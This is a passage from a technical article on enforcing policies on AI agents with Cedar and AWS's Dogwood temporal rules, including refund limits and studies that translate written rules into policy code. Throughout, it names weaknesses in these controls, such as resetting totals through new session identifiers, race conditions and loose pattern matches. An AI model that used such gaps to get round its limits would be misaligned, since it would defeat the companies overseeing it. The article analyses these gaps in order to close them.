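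Greenlight makes this separation more important. It can propose new rules as agents gain access to more tools and data, according to *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026). People still approve these proposals, but they may tire of reading them, just as they tire of reading an agent's requests. If the limit changes to match what agents have been doing, it no longer prevents drift.

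Setting the limit is also hard because, according to Bellamkonda, security, legal, communications and finance staff all need a say, and the result has to be precise enough for software to apply. A tighter limit sends more changes to reviewers, so companies will be tempted to loosen it whenever reviews slow down the work, even though that lets more changes through unread. Dickson recommends giving every rule a named owner, as companies do with firewall rules, so that someone has to answer for a decision to loosen the limit.

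The limit can also contain mistakes. The asterisk in the security team's pattern, `/issues/*/comments`, can stand for text that includes slashes, so the pattern also matches `/issues/7/settings/comments`. If the tracker had a page at that address for turning comments off, the agent could use it, and the solver would correctly report that the change was within the limit.

### Small rights that add up

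Suppose one change lets an agent read customer records and another lets it post to a public website. Either permission may be reasonable by itself, but an agent with both can publish the records. A containment check can't detect this, because it considers one request at a time. If *A* and *B* are the sets of requests that the agent could make after each change alone, and *L* now stands for the set of requests that the limit allows, then:

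```
if    A ⊆ L   and   B ⊆ L
then  A ∪ B ⊆ L
```

Whenever two permits pass separately, they also pass together. The company can't fix this by making the limit more precise about individual requests. It has to forbid one of the permissions entirely or ask a question about the combination, such as whether both of these searches succeed:

```
∃x :  N allows x  ∧  x reads a customer record
∃y :  N allows y  ∧  y sends data to an outside host
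```

Cedar's tools can run each search as an ordinary containment check, and a short script can alert a reviewer if both searches find a request. According to Dickson, Greenlight looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. He describes such combinations as the typical route to a data leak.

The alert will often be unhelpful. The online shop's refund agent has to read Dana's order and email Dana, so it would trigger the alert even if it never misused either permission. Removing either permission would stop it from doing its job. A better rule might block outside messages only after the agent has read somebody else's record, but that rule would depend on what the agent has already done.

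Dangerous combinations can also involve several agents. If one agent can read customer records, another can post to the website and both can use the same folder, a separate check on each agent will find nothing wrong. AWS plans to support multi-agent systems in Greenlight, but the preview doesn't include this.

### Reviewers who don't know what to ask

A reviewer who isn't a security specialist may not think to ask whether coder-3 could add members to a project. With an outer limit, the reviewer doesn't have to, because the security team writes the limit once and the solver compares every change with it. The reviewer also sees a specific request instead of a formula. This is the strongest practical argument for the method, and it also applies to OpenShell's two standard questions.

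However, these methods can't find a danger that nobody has included in the limit or the standard questions. Checks for conflicts don't fill this gap, because a consistent policy set can still permit something harmful. Dickson notes that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right, and he recommends that a person approve any irreversible action until the rules have proved reliable.

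A single counterexample can also mislead a reviewer. Someone who sees a POST to `/members` might add a forbid for that path and consider the problem solved, although the agent could still write to every other page. Running the check again would reveal another path, and after a few rounds the reviewer would probably realize that the permit itself was too broad. But a reviewer who can approve an exception with one click may stop before then. To measure how much the counterexamples help, a company could mix dangerous changes into its ordinary ones, show half of its reviewers only the edited policies and the other half the solver's results as well, and compare how many dangerous changes each group approves.

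## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

The shop's policies refuse a single refund of $300, but they allow three refunds of $100 one after another. Cedar policies are stateless, so the engine decides the third request exactly as it decided the first. Several kinds of rule depend on the agent's earlier actions:

| Kind of rule | Example | What the decision depends on |
|---|---|---|
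| Total or rate limit | At most $250 in refunds per conversation | The sum of earlier refunds |
| Required earlier step | A supervisor must first approve any refund above $500 | A recent approval of that charge |
| Forbidden sequence | No refund within a minute of the last one | The time of the last refund |
| Limit on where data may go | No public posts after reading a customer's record | What the agent has read |

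The AWS engineer Brooker (2026) gives an example with two rules: a refund may not exceed the purchase price, and each order may have only one refund. The first rule is stateless and can be checked against the order's record alone, but checking the second also requires knowing whether an earlier refund took place. If software outside the agent enforces both, the company can calculate the most it could lose, whatever an attacker writes in a prompt.

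### Keeping the count outside Cedar

Cedar can enforce a total if the shop's software keeps count and sends the figure with each request. For a limit of $250 per conversation, the refund permit's conditions become:

```
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= 100 &&
  context.refundedSoFar + context.amount <= 250 &&
  resource.customer == context.customer
};
```

If an agent requests three $100 refunds in a row, the software supplies prior totals of 0, 100, and 200. The third refund would bring the total to $300, so the engine denies the request. If the software omits the field, the permit produces an error and Cedar skips it, so the engine also denies the request.

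The solver can still analyze this policy because the running total is just another number in the request. It can prove that, whatever the amount and the running total, an allowed refund never brings their sum above $250. To conclude that the whole conversation stays within the limit, the shop needs a further argument, where *T(n)* is the total after *n* refunds and *a* is the next one:

```
T(0) = 0
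if the engine allows a, then T(n) + a <= 250
T(n+1) = T(n) + a
therefore T(n) <= 250 for every n
```

The solver proves only the second line. The first and third are claims about the shop's own code, which has to start the count at zero, add every refund exactly once, and finish each update before the next decision.

The last requirement is easy to miss. Suppose the total is $100 and the agent sends two $100 requests at once. If the software reads the total for both before updating it, the engine checks a sum of $200 each time and allows both, which brings the real total to $300. Privy, a digital wallet provider, warns customers that its policy system has this problem. The system updates running totals only after signing a transaction, so simultaneous requests can all pass, and Privy describes these limits as meant for "disaster prevention". A stricter program would add the amount to the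 total before paying, in a single step that no other request can interrupt, and subtract it if the payment definitely failed.

Other rules can work the same way, using fields that show whether a supervisor approved the charge or whether the agent has read a customer's record. But each rule needs new code to maintain its field, and anyone reading the policy has to find that code to learn what the field means.

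### Dogwood, an extension of Cedar

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can refer to an agent's past actions. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and a `forbid` rule whose conditions are met still overrides any `permit` rule. Dogwood adds temporal conditions, which go in a block marked `temporal`.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a bank's customer service agent as an example. The bank requires a supervisor to have approved the specific charge within the last 30 minutes before the agent refunds more than $500. Slightly adapted, the policy is:

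```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
// covers large refunds only
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
// lifted by a recent approval of the same charge
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m
    AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,
      output.approved: true
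    }
};
```

Inside the inner brackets, the names on the left are fields of the earlier event. The `charge_id` line requires the approved charge to be the one the agent is now trying to refund, so the agent can't use approval for a $600 charge to refund a different one. The model can request approval, but the value "approved" comes from the approval tool's reply.

AgentCore keeps a history of events for each session, which is a series of related calls. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, each action can produce three kinds of event:

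| Event | When AgentCore records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | It authorizes a call | The call's arguments |
| Response | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the results |
| Error | A policy denies the call, or the tool returns an error | The arguments |

When a call arrives, the policy engine looks up the relevant events and works out whether each temporal condition holds. InfoQ explains that Dogwood translates the condition into a Cedar context field and fills in the answer before Cedar makes the decision. In effect, Cedar evaluates something like this:

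```
forbid (...)
when   { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless { context.approvedWithin30m };
```

Dogwood therefore automates the first remedy. Cedar still evaluates one request with some added facts, but a shared interpreter computes those facts from a readable rule in the policy. This replaces the counting code that each team would otherwise write, though the interpreter and the event log still have to be correct.

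AWS offers the open-source interpreter for testing the language, not for production use. AgentCore runs Dogwood policies as a service, and AWS has since released a separate Dogwood Local Engine.

### How a monitor evaluates temporal conditions

Dogwood is based on part of metric first-order temporal logic. Temporal logic has operators that relate one moment to another. "Metric" means that the operators can have time limits, and "first-order" means that formulas can use variables for data such as charge numbers. If event *i* is the current call and *t(i)* is its time, the two main operators mean roughly this:

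```
formerly within w P:
  some event j, no later than i, satisfies P
  and t(i) - t(j) <= w

P since within w Q:
  some event j, no later than i, satisfies Q
  and t(i) - t(j) <= w
  and every event after j, up to i, satisfies P
```

The `since` operator can make an approval valid for only one use. The policy permits a refund if no refund has been completed since the last approval. Completing a refund makes this condition false until a supervisor approves another.

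A run-time monitor is a program that checks events against such formulas as the events happen. Because these operators refer only to past events, the monitor can always give an answer when the agent makes a call. It couldn't do so for a rule that the agent must eventually email the customer about every refund, since the agent might still send the email later. InfoQ lists rules of this kind among AWS's plans for Dogwood.

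A monitor doesn't always have to keep the whole history. For the approval rule, it only has to store the time of the latest approval for each charge. A refund total over the last 24 hours takes more memory, because the monitor has to store the time and amount of each refund to subtract it when it leaves the window. AWS acknowledges that Dogwood's evaluation time can grow with the event log.

Researchers have also built monitors that do more than allow or deny a call. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, if an agent starts a financial transaction above a set amount, the response can be to ask the user for confirmation or to make the model reconsider its plan. Asking the user keeps the decision outside the model. Making the model reconsider may catch its own mistakes,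 but it is a weak defense against an attacker who has already misled it.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) turns an agent's inputs and outputs into formal events and uses them to estimate the probability that the agent will fail. An estimate helps with questions such as whether an agent is likely to get stuck before finishing its work. It can't replace an exact check on a refund total, because the shop has the figures and can add them up.

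### A limit on total refunds in Dogwood

To limit refunds to $250 per session, the shop could adapt AWS's example of a cumulative budget:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum dollars for (dollars: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
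        AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund"
          ::request{ eventResource: resource,
                     input.amount: dollars }
        && tp(pos)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 250
};
```

The inner part finds every refund request from the last 24 hours, with its amount (`dollars`) and its position in the history (`pos`). Including the position keeps two $100 refunds separate, so both count. The sum includes the call the engine is deciding. Dogwood also has a shorthand, `sum_within`, for such totals.

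With a separate permit for refunds of up to $100, the engine allows the first two $100 refunds and denies the third, which would bring the total to $300. If the agent then asks for $50, the result depends on whether the refused request counts. The documentation describes request events as recorded for "each authorized request", which suggests that the refused request doesn't count, so the total would be exactly $250 and the engine would allow the refund. But AWS's article on the bank agent treats these events as attempts, including refused ones, so the total would be $350 and the engine would deny the refund.

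Before relying on the limit, the shop should test whether refused requests count toward the total. If they do, an agent could lower its total by requesting a refund of minus $100, even though the permit refuses it. The sum should therefore include only positive amounts.

Counting responses instead of requests would avoid the question but create a worse problem. In AWS's example, an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 limit. No transfer has finished when the engine makes its decisions, so a policy that adds up responses computes a total of zero each time and allows all three. A policy that adds up requests, which differs by one word, denies the third.

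These rules are easy to get wrong, even in AWS's own examples. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that trades shares for clients of a private bank. The bank wants total trades to stay below $60,000 and each trade to follow a recent price check. The article writes each requirement as a separate permit. Since one satisfied permit is enough to allow a trade, a trade that breaks the $60,000 limit still goes through if the agent has just checked the price. To prevent this, the limit has to be a forbid, or all the requirements have to be in the same permit.

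Another rule in the article is supposed to stop the agent from trading when the human adviser has been absent for 15 minutes. Shortened, it reads:

```
permit (... trades ...)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 15m (... adviser interaction ...)
};
```

This permit applies only when the adviser has *not* interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes, which is the opposite of what the bank wants. Replacing "unless" with "when" fixes it.

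### What a solver can still prove

Cedar's analysis could find faults like these in a stateless policy. According to InfoQ, however, Cedar's analysis tools don't work on temporal conditions, so AWS created a separate language instead of adding them to Cedar. Dogwood's tools still check that a policy is well formed and that every name in it exists in the schema, but the adviser rule could pass those checks.

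Rules that depend on the agent's past actions are harder to analyze because the solver would have to cover every possible history as well as every possible request. For first-order temporal logic in general, no procedure can determine, for every formula, whether some history satisfies it. Dogwood uses only part of that logic, so exact analysis of some Dogwood policies may still be possible.

A company can keep its most important guarantees by writing them as ordinary Cedar policies. The shop's limit on a single refund needs no memory, so it can be a plain forbid:

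```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource
) unless {
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

To check this forbid, the shop combines it with a permit that allows everything and uses the solver to search for an allowed refund outside the limits. If none exists, no temporal permit added later can allow one, because a satisfied forbid always overrides a permit. Only the rules that need the history are left without a proof.

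In principle, a solver could also analyze the translated policies by treating each temporal condition as an unknown true-or-false value. Any proof would hold for every history, but the solver might return a counterexample that is impossible, such as a history with an approval in the last five minutes but none in the last hour. The analysis would be sound but not complete, like that of AWS's older system Zelkova.

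Auditing also becomes harder, because an auditor rerunning an old decision now needs the session's history as well as the inputs Cedar requires. According to InfoQ, the instructions in Dogwood's repository for running the language are to use trusted timestamps, authenticate events, store the history durably and keep each customer's history separate.

### Where data may go after the agent reads it

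In the previous section, a containment check couldn't detect the danger of an agent that may both read customer records and post to a public website. Dogwood can allow each action but forbid the dangerous order:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Website__post",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"..."
) when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Orders__read_order"::response{
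      eventResource: resource
    }
};
```

After the agent reads one order, it can't post anything in that session for 24 hours, even a notice about opening hours. The rule is crude, but the agent can't get around it by rewording a customer's details, because the engine doesn't check the content of the post.

The shop couldn't apply such a rule to email, because the refund agent has to read Dana's order and then email her. A narrower rule would let the agent email only an address that an earlier order lookup returned. A similar bank policy in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only if the agent looked up the destination account within the last hour. This stops the agent from transferring money to an account number it invented, but an attacker could still persuade the agent to look up the attacker's account first. The bank therefore also has to restrict lookups.

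Matching the address also doesn't control what the email contains, so the agent could send Dana another customer's details. In ordinary software, programmers handle this by labeling data with its source and keeping the label whenever the program copies or combines the data. This is difficult with a language model because anything it writes could depend on anything it has read. The software could label all of the model's later output as sensitive, but that amounts to the blanket rule again. Alternatively, the software could withhold the records and give the model only references to them, such as "the address on order 1001", which other software replaces with the actual values when sending the email.

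### Sessions, shared budgets and lost replies

A Dogwood rule in AgentCore applies only within one session. The software that calls the gateway chooses the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. AWS therefore warns that a rate limit applies within a session but not across all of a caller's sessions. If the agent's own code can choose the identifier, a manipulated agent may be able to reset its total by choosing a new one. The shop should have a separate program assign identifiers that the agent can't change.

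Even then, a customer who starts three conversations could receive $250 in each. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends the current sessions, which resets every refund total even if the change has nothing to do with refunds. No window can be longer than 24 hours, which rules out a monthly limit.

These rules would catch more in a longer or broader session, but AgentCore can authorize only one request at a time in each session, so AWS recommends keeping sessions as narrow as possible. AgentCore also combines the session identifier with the user's identity, so calls made under two identities have separate histories even if they use the same session identifier.

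These rules make it hard for several agents to share a budget. If ten support agents may together refund $1,000 a day, AgentCore can't add up their refunds across sessions. AWS gives a similar limit on a customer's transfers as an example of a rule that can't be enforced however it is worded. A shop with this limit would do better to keep the total in one database, pass it to Cedar, and have each agent's software reserve money before it pays a refund. AWS plans to add rules for handing work between agents and for locks, which let only one agent use something at a time.

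A lost response could let the agent refund a customer twice. Suppose the payment service issues a refund, but the connection fails before the response reaches the gateway. The refund still counts toward a limit on requests, but it doesn't use up the one-time approval, because only a recorded response does that. The agent could then try again under the same approval. Two refund calls sent close together could also both pass, because the first response may not be recorded before the second call is checked. The payment service can prevent this by refusing a second refund with the same charge number, which is safer than relying on the history alone.

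To keep histories manageable, AgentCore deletes events after 24 hours and allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine, each with up to three temporal operators. A company that runs Dogwood itself has to decide how long to keep events. A longer history is slower to search and holds more sensitive customer data. But if the company deletes an event while a policy's time window still covers it, the engine could allow a refund or a post that the policy should have blocked.

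## From written rules to policies: what can be stated and how accurately it is translated

Few companies have their rules in a policy language. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted by CBINEWS, says most company policy is in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in unrecorded exceptions. Before an engine can enforce any of it, someone has to pick out the rules it can check and translate them accurately. Language models now do much of the translating.

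### Which written rules an engine can check

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) looked for checkable rules in 80 benchmarks of AI agent security and safety. About 61% give the agent no rules and rely on its common sense. Another 24% give only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven benchmarks state rules precise enough to check an agent's actions against. Five of those seven have rules for the agent as a whole rather than for one task, and all five concern agents with jobs narrow enough that people can list the tools and likely requests in advance.

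Hong and colleagues then judged whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the rules for three agents. τ²-Bench tests an airline's customer service agent, and CAR-bench tests a voice assistant in a car. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, has no safety rules, so the researchers generated 88. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 of them, and an automated hazard analysis supplied the other 38. The table leaves out sentences that only give information or that the agent's behavior can't fulfill.

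| Benchmark | Rules for the agent | Enforceable by code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| Total | 126 | 93 | 74% |

About two thirds of the 93 enforceable rules need only a check on a tool's arguments and related data just before the tool runs, and Cedar is best suited to rules of this kind. Only five need a record of earlier steps or a way to track where data goes. Most of the others need something Cedar can't do alone, such as a fixed dialog for user confirmation. Cedar can require the confirmation, but other software has to request it and report the answer.

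One airline rule that fits forbids the agent to cancel a trip if the passenger has already flown any part of it. In Cedar it could be:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"cancel_ticket",
  resource
) unless {
  resource has flown && !resource.flown
};
```

The airline's software has to supply the "flown" attribute. τ²-Bench states this rule only in the agent's instructions, so the tool still cancels the ticket if the model fails to apply the rule.

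The rule that customers may cancel only their own tickets can be stated as a policy once the tool is redesigned. The original `cancel_ticket` takes only a ticket number, so a check cannot identify the customer making the request. Hong and colleagues added a customer identifier, which the check compares with the ticket's owner. They had to add similar arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. In their version the model fills in the identifier, so an attacker might get it to enter the owner's. A company should take the identifier from the login token instead.

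The airline also tells its agent not to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Whether a customer has asked depends on the meaning of the conversation, which Cedar can't evaluate. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". An engine could enforce this, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get no compensation, and the agent could still promise it in its reply.

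Rules about tone, not inventing facts and asking questions in a set order are also hard to enforce this way. AWS says the same of rules that require a change instead of a decision. An engine can refuse to store a note that contains a Social Security number, but it can't remove the number. Other rules depend on facts that the language can't determine. Dogwood has no days of the week or holiday calendar, so it can't by itself block wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays.

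### Whether enforcement gets in the way of the work

Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without code that enforced the rules. The full rules were in the agent's instructions both times.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
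| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, no run broke an enforceable rule. This was necessarily so, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the checks enforce. The more informative result is that the agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The gains for the car and medical agents are statistically significant, but those for the airline agent, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a refused call returns a message naming the broken rule, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

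The researchers wrote these checks by hand and tested them on the benchmarks' own data, so a company starting from a rough handbook should expect more mistakes. They coded only 23 of the 34 enforceable medical rules. The benchmark already enforced one of the others, and the remaining ten needed a medical expert to supply information missing from the text, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

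### From an English sentence to a Cedar policy in AgentCore

AWS's AgentCore can write the policy from a description. According to AWS, a developer can type "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars" into a command-line tool and receive a Cedar policy. AWS describes these steps:

1. A program builds a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model translates the sentence into one or more candidate policies.
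3. Cedar's validator checks that each candidate uses only tools and arguments in the schema.
4. Cedar Analysis uses a solver to look for candidates that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions.

The table shows how these checks would treat five possible conditions for the $1,000 rule, where "amount" is an argument of the refund tool.

| Candidate condition | Result |
|---|---|
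| total < 1000 | The validator rejects it because the tool has no argument called "total" |
| amount < 1000 or amount >= 1000 | The solver finds that it allows every amount |
| amount < 1000 and amount > 1000 | The solver finds that it can never be true |
| amount < 100 | It passes |
| amount < 1000 | It passes |

The checks catch many of a model's errors in names or logic. They can't distinguish the last two conditions, because neither the validator nor the solver uses the English sentence.

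In August 2026 AWS extended the translator to whole documents and to Dogwood. The translator now splits compound sentences into single rules and sets aside those it can't enforce. It translates the rest and sends any compiler errors back to the model for a limited number of attempts. Setting rules aside before translation is sensible, because a model asked to translate an unenforceable rule may produce a valid policy that does something else. The author receives each policy next to its sentence, and a list of the rules the translator set aside.

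AWS demonstrates this on the rules for the bank agent from the previous section. One rule allows the agent to issue refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and only for $2,500 or less. The translator turned this into a permit with two conditions, one that checks the time of the call against those hours and another that requires `context.input.amount <= 2500`. The permit matches the written rule but, like the shop's original permit, it allows a refund of minus $50, which did not need to be excluded in a rule written for human staff.

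Another result is riskier. The bank forbids a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that account in the last 15 minutes, but the translator turned this into a permit for transfers that follow such a check. As with the share-trading permits in the previous section, a second permit would undo the requirement. If the document also contained the sentence "customers may move money between their own accounts", for example, the agent could make transfers without checking anyone's identity. Under AWS's convention, a sentence limiting an action becomes a forbid, but the translator didn't follow it here. AWS's article gives no figures for how often the translations are right.

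### Rules drafted from a company's documents

With AgentCore's translator, a person supplies the rules. According to Pogorelec, Greenlight uses a language model to draft policies from materials that teams select, such as procedures, security standards, operating manuals and logs of past tool calls. A developer starts the process by typing "govern my agent" into a coding assistant. Greenlight checks the drafts for conflicting rules, and then people review them.

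This could save a lot of work. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, has to follow thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Few companies could afford to have specialists write them all in Cedar.

But the model now also selects which passages are rules. If it misses a sentence on page 40 of a manual, there is no conflict for the check to find. Greenlight blocks tools that nobody has approved, so a forgotten tool stays unavailable. A forgotten condition on an approved tool is more dangerous, because the tool still works and nothing shows that a limit is missing. Drafts based on logs have a different weakness. If the shop's staff have been approving $150 refunds against the rules, those refunds appear in the logs as normal practice.

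### A medical policy in Cedar

Researchers at the company Sondera tested automatic translation on the 88 medical rules from the earlier study. Their paper, *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), describes a loop with a generator and two critics. A program first builds a Cedar schema from the tool definitions. The generator, Gemini 3 Pro, then writes candidate policies from the agent's instructions, the tools and the rules.

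The "hard critic" is Cedar's software, which checks syntax and the schema and looks for policies that conflict or have no effect. It can send errors back up to three times. The "soft critic" is two calls to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which check whether the policies match the English text. The soft critic can therefore catch a wrong limit that would pass the hard critic, but because it is a language model, it can also misinterpret the rule.

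Mondl and colleagues evaluated the policies by replaying recorded runs of medical agents through a Cedar engine. They counted a run as blocked if the policies denied any of its calls. The tasks were either ordinary, such as ordering medication, or adversarial, with a simulated user trying to make the agent break a rule. The table covers runs in which the agent tried to write to the medical record. "Generic" means the agent composed its own web requests, and "specific" means it had one tool for each function.

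| Tasks | Agent's tools | Runs with an attempted write | Blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Generic | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Specific | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | Specific, with hand-coded checks | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | Generic | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Specific | 33 | 33 |
| Adversarial | Specific, with hand-coded checks | 32 | 32 |

Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rates as evidence of coverage, since Hong and colleagues had coded only 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Using all 88 as the baseline overstates the gap, because 31 were not rules for the agent's behavior and code could not enforce another 23. Mondl and colleagues don't report how many of the 88 their policies cover.

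A high block rate is also a poor measure of quality, because a single policy that refused every write would score 100% in every row. The policies blocked nearly every write on the ordinary tasks, as they did on the adversarial ones, so they barely distinguish normal work from an attack. The study didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job.

Other figures suggest that it often couldn't have. With the hand-coded checks on, agents in the earlier study completed 67% of the 300 ordinary tasks, or about 201. Cedar blocked 167 of the 300 runs in that condition, including some that only read data. If these are the same runs, then the number that were both successful and blocked is at least:

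```
201 + 167 - 300 = 68
```

So at least about 68 runs that finished the task correctly and obeyed all the hand-coded rules contained a call that the Cedar policies would have denied.

### Why the medical policies blocked so much

The appendix lists how often each policy fired but doesn't separate the ordinary runs from the adversarial ones. Two policies fired 416 times each. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity before a write, and the other requires the user to confirm the write. Both read the same true-or-false field, `pending_write_confirmed`, which ordinary software sets after searching the conversation for a restatement and a confirmation.

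There are two likely explanations, which would need different remedies. The agents may have skipped the confirmation, in which case the refusals were right and a live agent could ask the user and try again. Or the software may have failed to recognize confirmations that users gave. The second explanation is worth checking, because the hand-coded system had a tool that asked users to reply "CONFIRM", yet Cedar still blocked 85 of the 86 writing runs that used it. A recording can't settle this, because the agent in it never learns that Cedar refused a call.

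A policy about tool errors fired 346 times. The written rule tells the agent to stop after an error, report it and propose safe next steps. Simplified, the Cedar version is:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"PreToolUse",
  resource
) when {
  context.session.last_tool_error
};
```

It refuses every tool call while the last tool result is an error. A refused call produces no new result, so unless other software resets the field, one error could block the agent from using its tools for the rest of the session. Refusing every call would also stop the agent from trying a safer call after reading an error message, the kind of recovery that Hong and colleagues credit for their higher completion rates.

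Some of the strictness came from the hand-coded system's program rather than the written rules. To make the comparison fair, Mondl and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to copy further constraints from that program. According to the labels in the appendix, these account for 20 of the 39 forbid policies. One blocks any order for a medical service with a stated priority other than "stat", meaning urgent, and it fired 280 times. The written rules do almost the opposite, forbidding the agent from marking an order "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. With both policies loaded, the agent can't place an order marked "routine". The hard critic wouldn't flag this as a contradiction, because an order that the user described as urgent satisfies both.

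Other policies are too loose. One should stop the agent from searching clinical data without naming a patient. It looks for this text in the call's arguments:

```
"patient_id":null
```

If a call omits the field, the text doesn't appear and the policy doesn't apply. The policy is valid and fits the schema, and its one-line description is correct.

Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to turn the protection off when policies are too narrow. A better test would run the agent live with the policies on, show it the reason for each refusal, and report both completed tasks and blocked attacks.

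### Agreeing on the meaning before writing the policy

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, take a different approach. Their system first builds a formal target that a reviewer has approved, and only then has a model write the policy. The reviewer can be a person or another language model. The target has two parts. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling is the set of all requests that it may allow:

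```
floor  ⊆  requests the policy allows  ⊆  ceiling
```

AutoCedar builds the target in small pieces. A model maps each sentence of the document to the kind of request it affects, such as a refund by an employee. For each requirement, the model writes one Cedar condition, which the reviewer sees in plain English next to the original sentence. A program combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings without using a model. If the document doesn't specify whether its list of allowed cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. For a complete list, the floor and ceiling are the same, so the policy must match them exactly.

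The model then writes a policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the target. If the policy allows a request outside the ceiling, the model receives that request and an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy denies a request inside the floor, the instruction is to loosen the policy. The model gets up to 20 attempts. It can't change the target, so it can't pass by weakening the test.

Vatsa and colleagues measured how much this feedback helped on 100 tasks, using GPT-5.5 at a low reasoning setting. Each task included a ready-made schema and target.

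| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and description, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Schema, description and target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the checker's own messages | 94 | 0.10 |
| Repeated attempts with AutoCedar's instructions | 100 | 0 |

Seeing the target made the models' failures much smaller but did not reduce their number. With repeated feedback, both GPT-5.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 solved all 221 tasks in the full benchmark, CedarBench, in an average of fewer than three attempts and for less than five cents per task. With only a description and no feedback, GPT-5.5 produced a schema and policy that passed Cedar's validator on the first attempt for 155 tasks, while Haiku 4.5 did so for none.

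These results show that models can meet a formal target, but companies start with requirements written in English. For a harder test, Vatsa and colleagues prepared 200 cases, each with a written requirement, a schema and a correct policy hidden from both systems. They compared AutoCedar, running on GPT-6-Luna, with the same model writing the policy directly. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 for the model's direct attempts.

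In another test, both systems wrote their own schemas from existing requirements for course registration, conference reviewing and medical records. The researchers then put 316 requests to the resulting policies:

| Result | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the schema could express | 270 | 253 |
| Of those, decided correctly | 268 | 109 |

Most of the direct method's errors involved the medical records, where its schema used generic resources and broad actions. The schema could express nearly every request, but it omitted the distinctions the rules depended on.

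Vatsa and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models reconstructed existing policies. Models without explicit reasoning produced an equivalent policy in 45.8% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 93.7%. That task was different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 66% and 89% on the 200 cases. Together, the two sets of results suggest that current models usually write the right policy when the requirement is clear, but not often enough for a company to load the policy without checking it.

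Of AutoCedar's 200 runs, 197 finished, and 19 of those produced a wrong policy. Each of the 19 policies had passed every check against its target, so the target was wrong. In 17 of the 19, the floor included requests that the correct policy denies, so the generated policy had to allow them.

In the study's worked example, such an error gets past a reviewer. A musician's rules allow the producer to download the tracks of her new album. The model wrote the condition `principal.isProducer`, and a model acting as reviewer approved it. This condition lets anyone recorded as a producer download the tracks, including producers who never worked on that album. The automatic checks did not flag it, though Vatsa and colleagues use it to show how a later correction would work.

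The study didn't test AutoCedar with human reviewers. The 200 requirements are also clearer than most real documents, because a model wrote them from structured specifications. The share of wrong targets could easily be higher for old handbooks with gaps and unwritten exceptions.

### A policy that is valid but not what the author meant

Even in careful documentation, a policy may not match the sentence it is meant to implement. In an AWS guide to AgentCore, the written requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`. A refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement, but the policy denies it. The policy has correct syntax, fits the schema and contains no contradiction, so checks for those properties would not catch the error.

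A sentence can also have several reasonable meanings. Suppose the shop's handbook says "refunds over 100 dollars need a manager", and existing permits let support agents and managers refund up to $500. One translation is:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount > 100
} unless {
  principal in Team::"managers"
};
```

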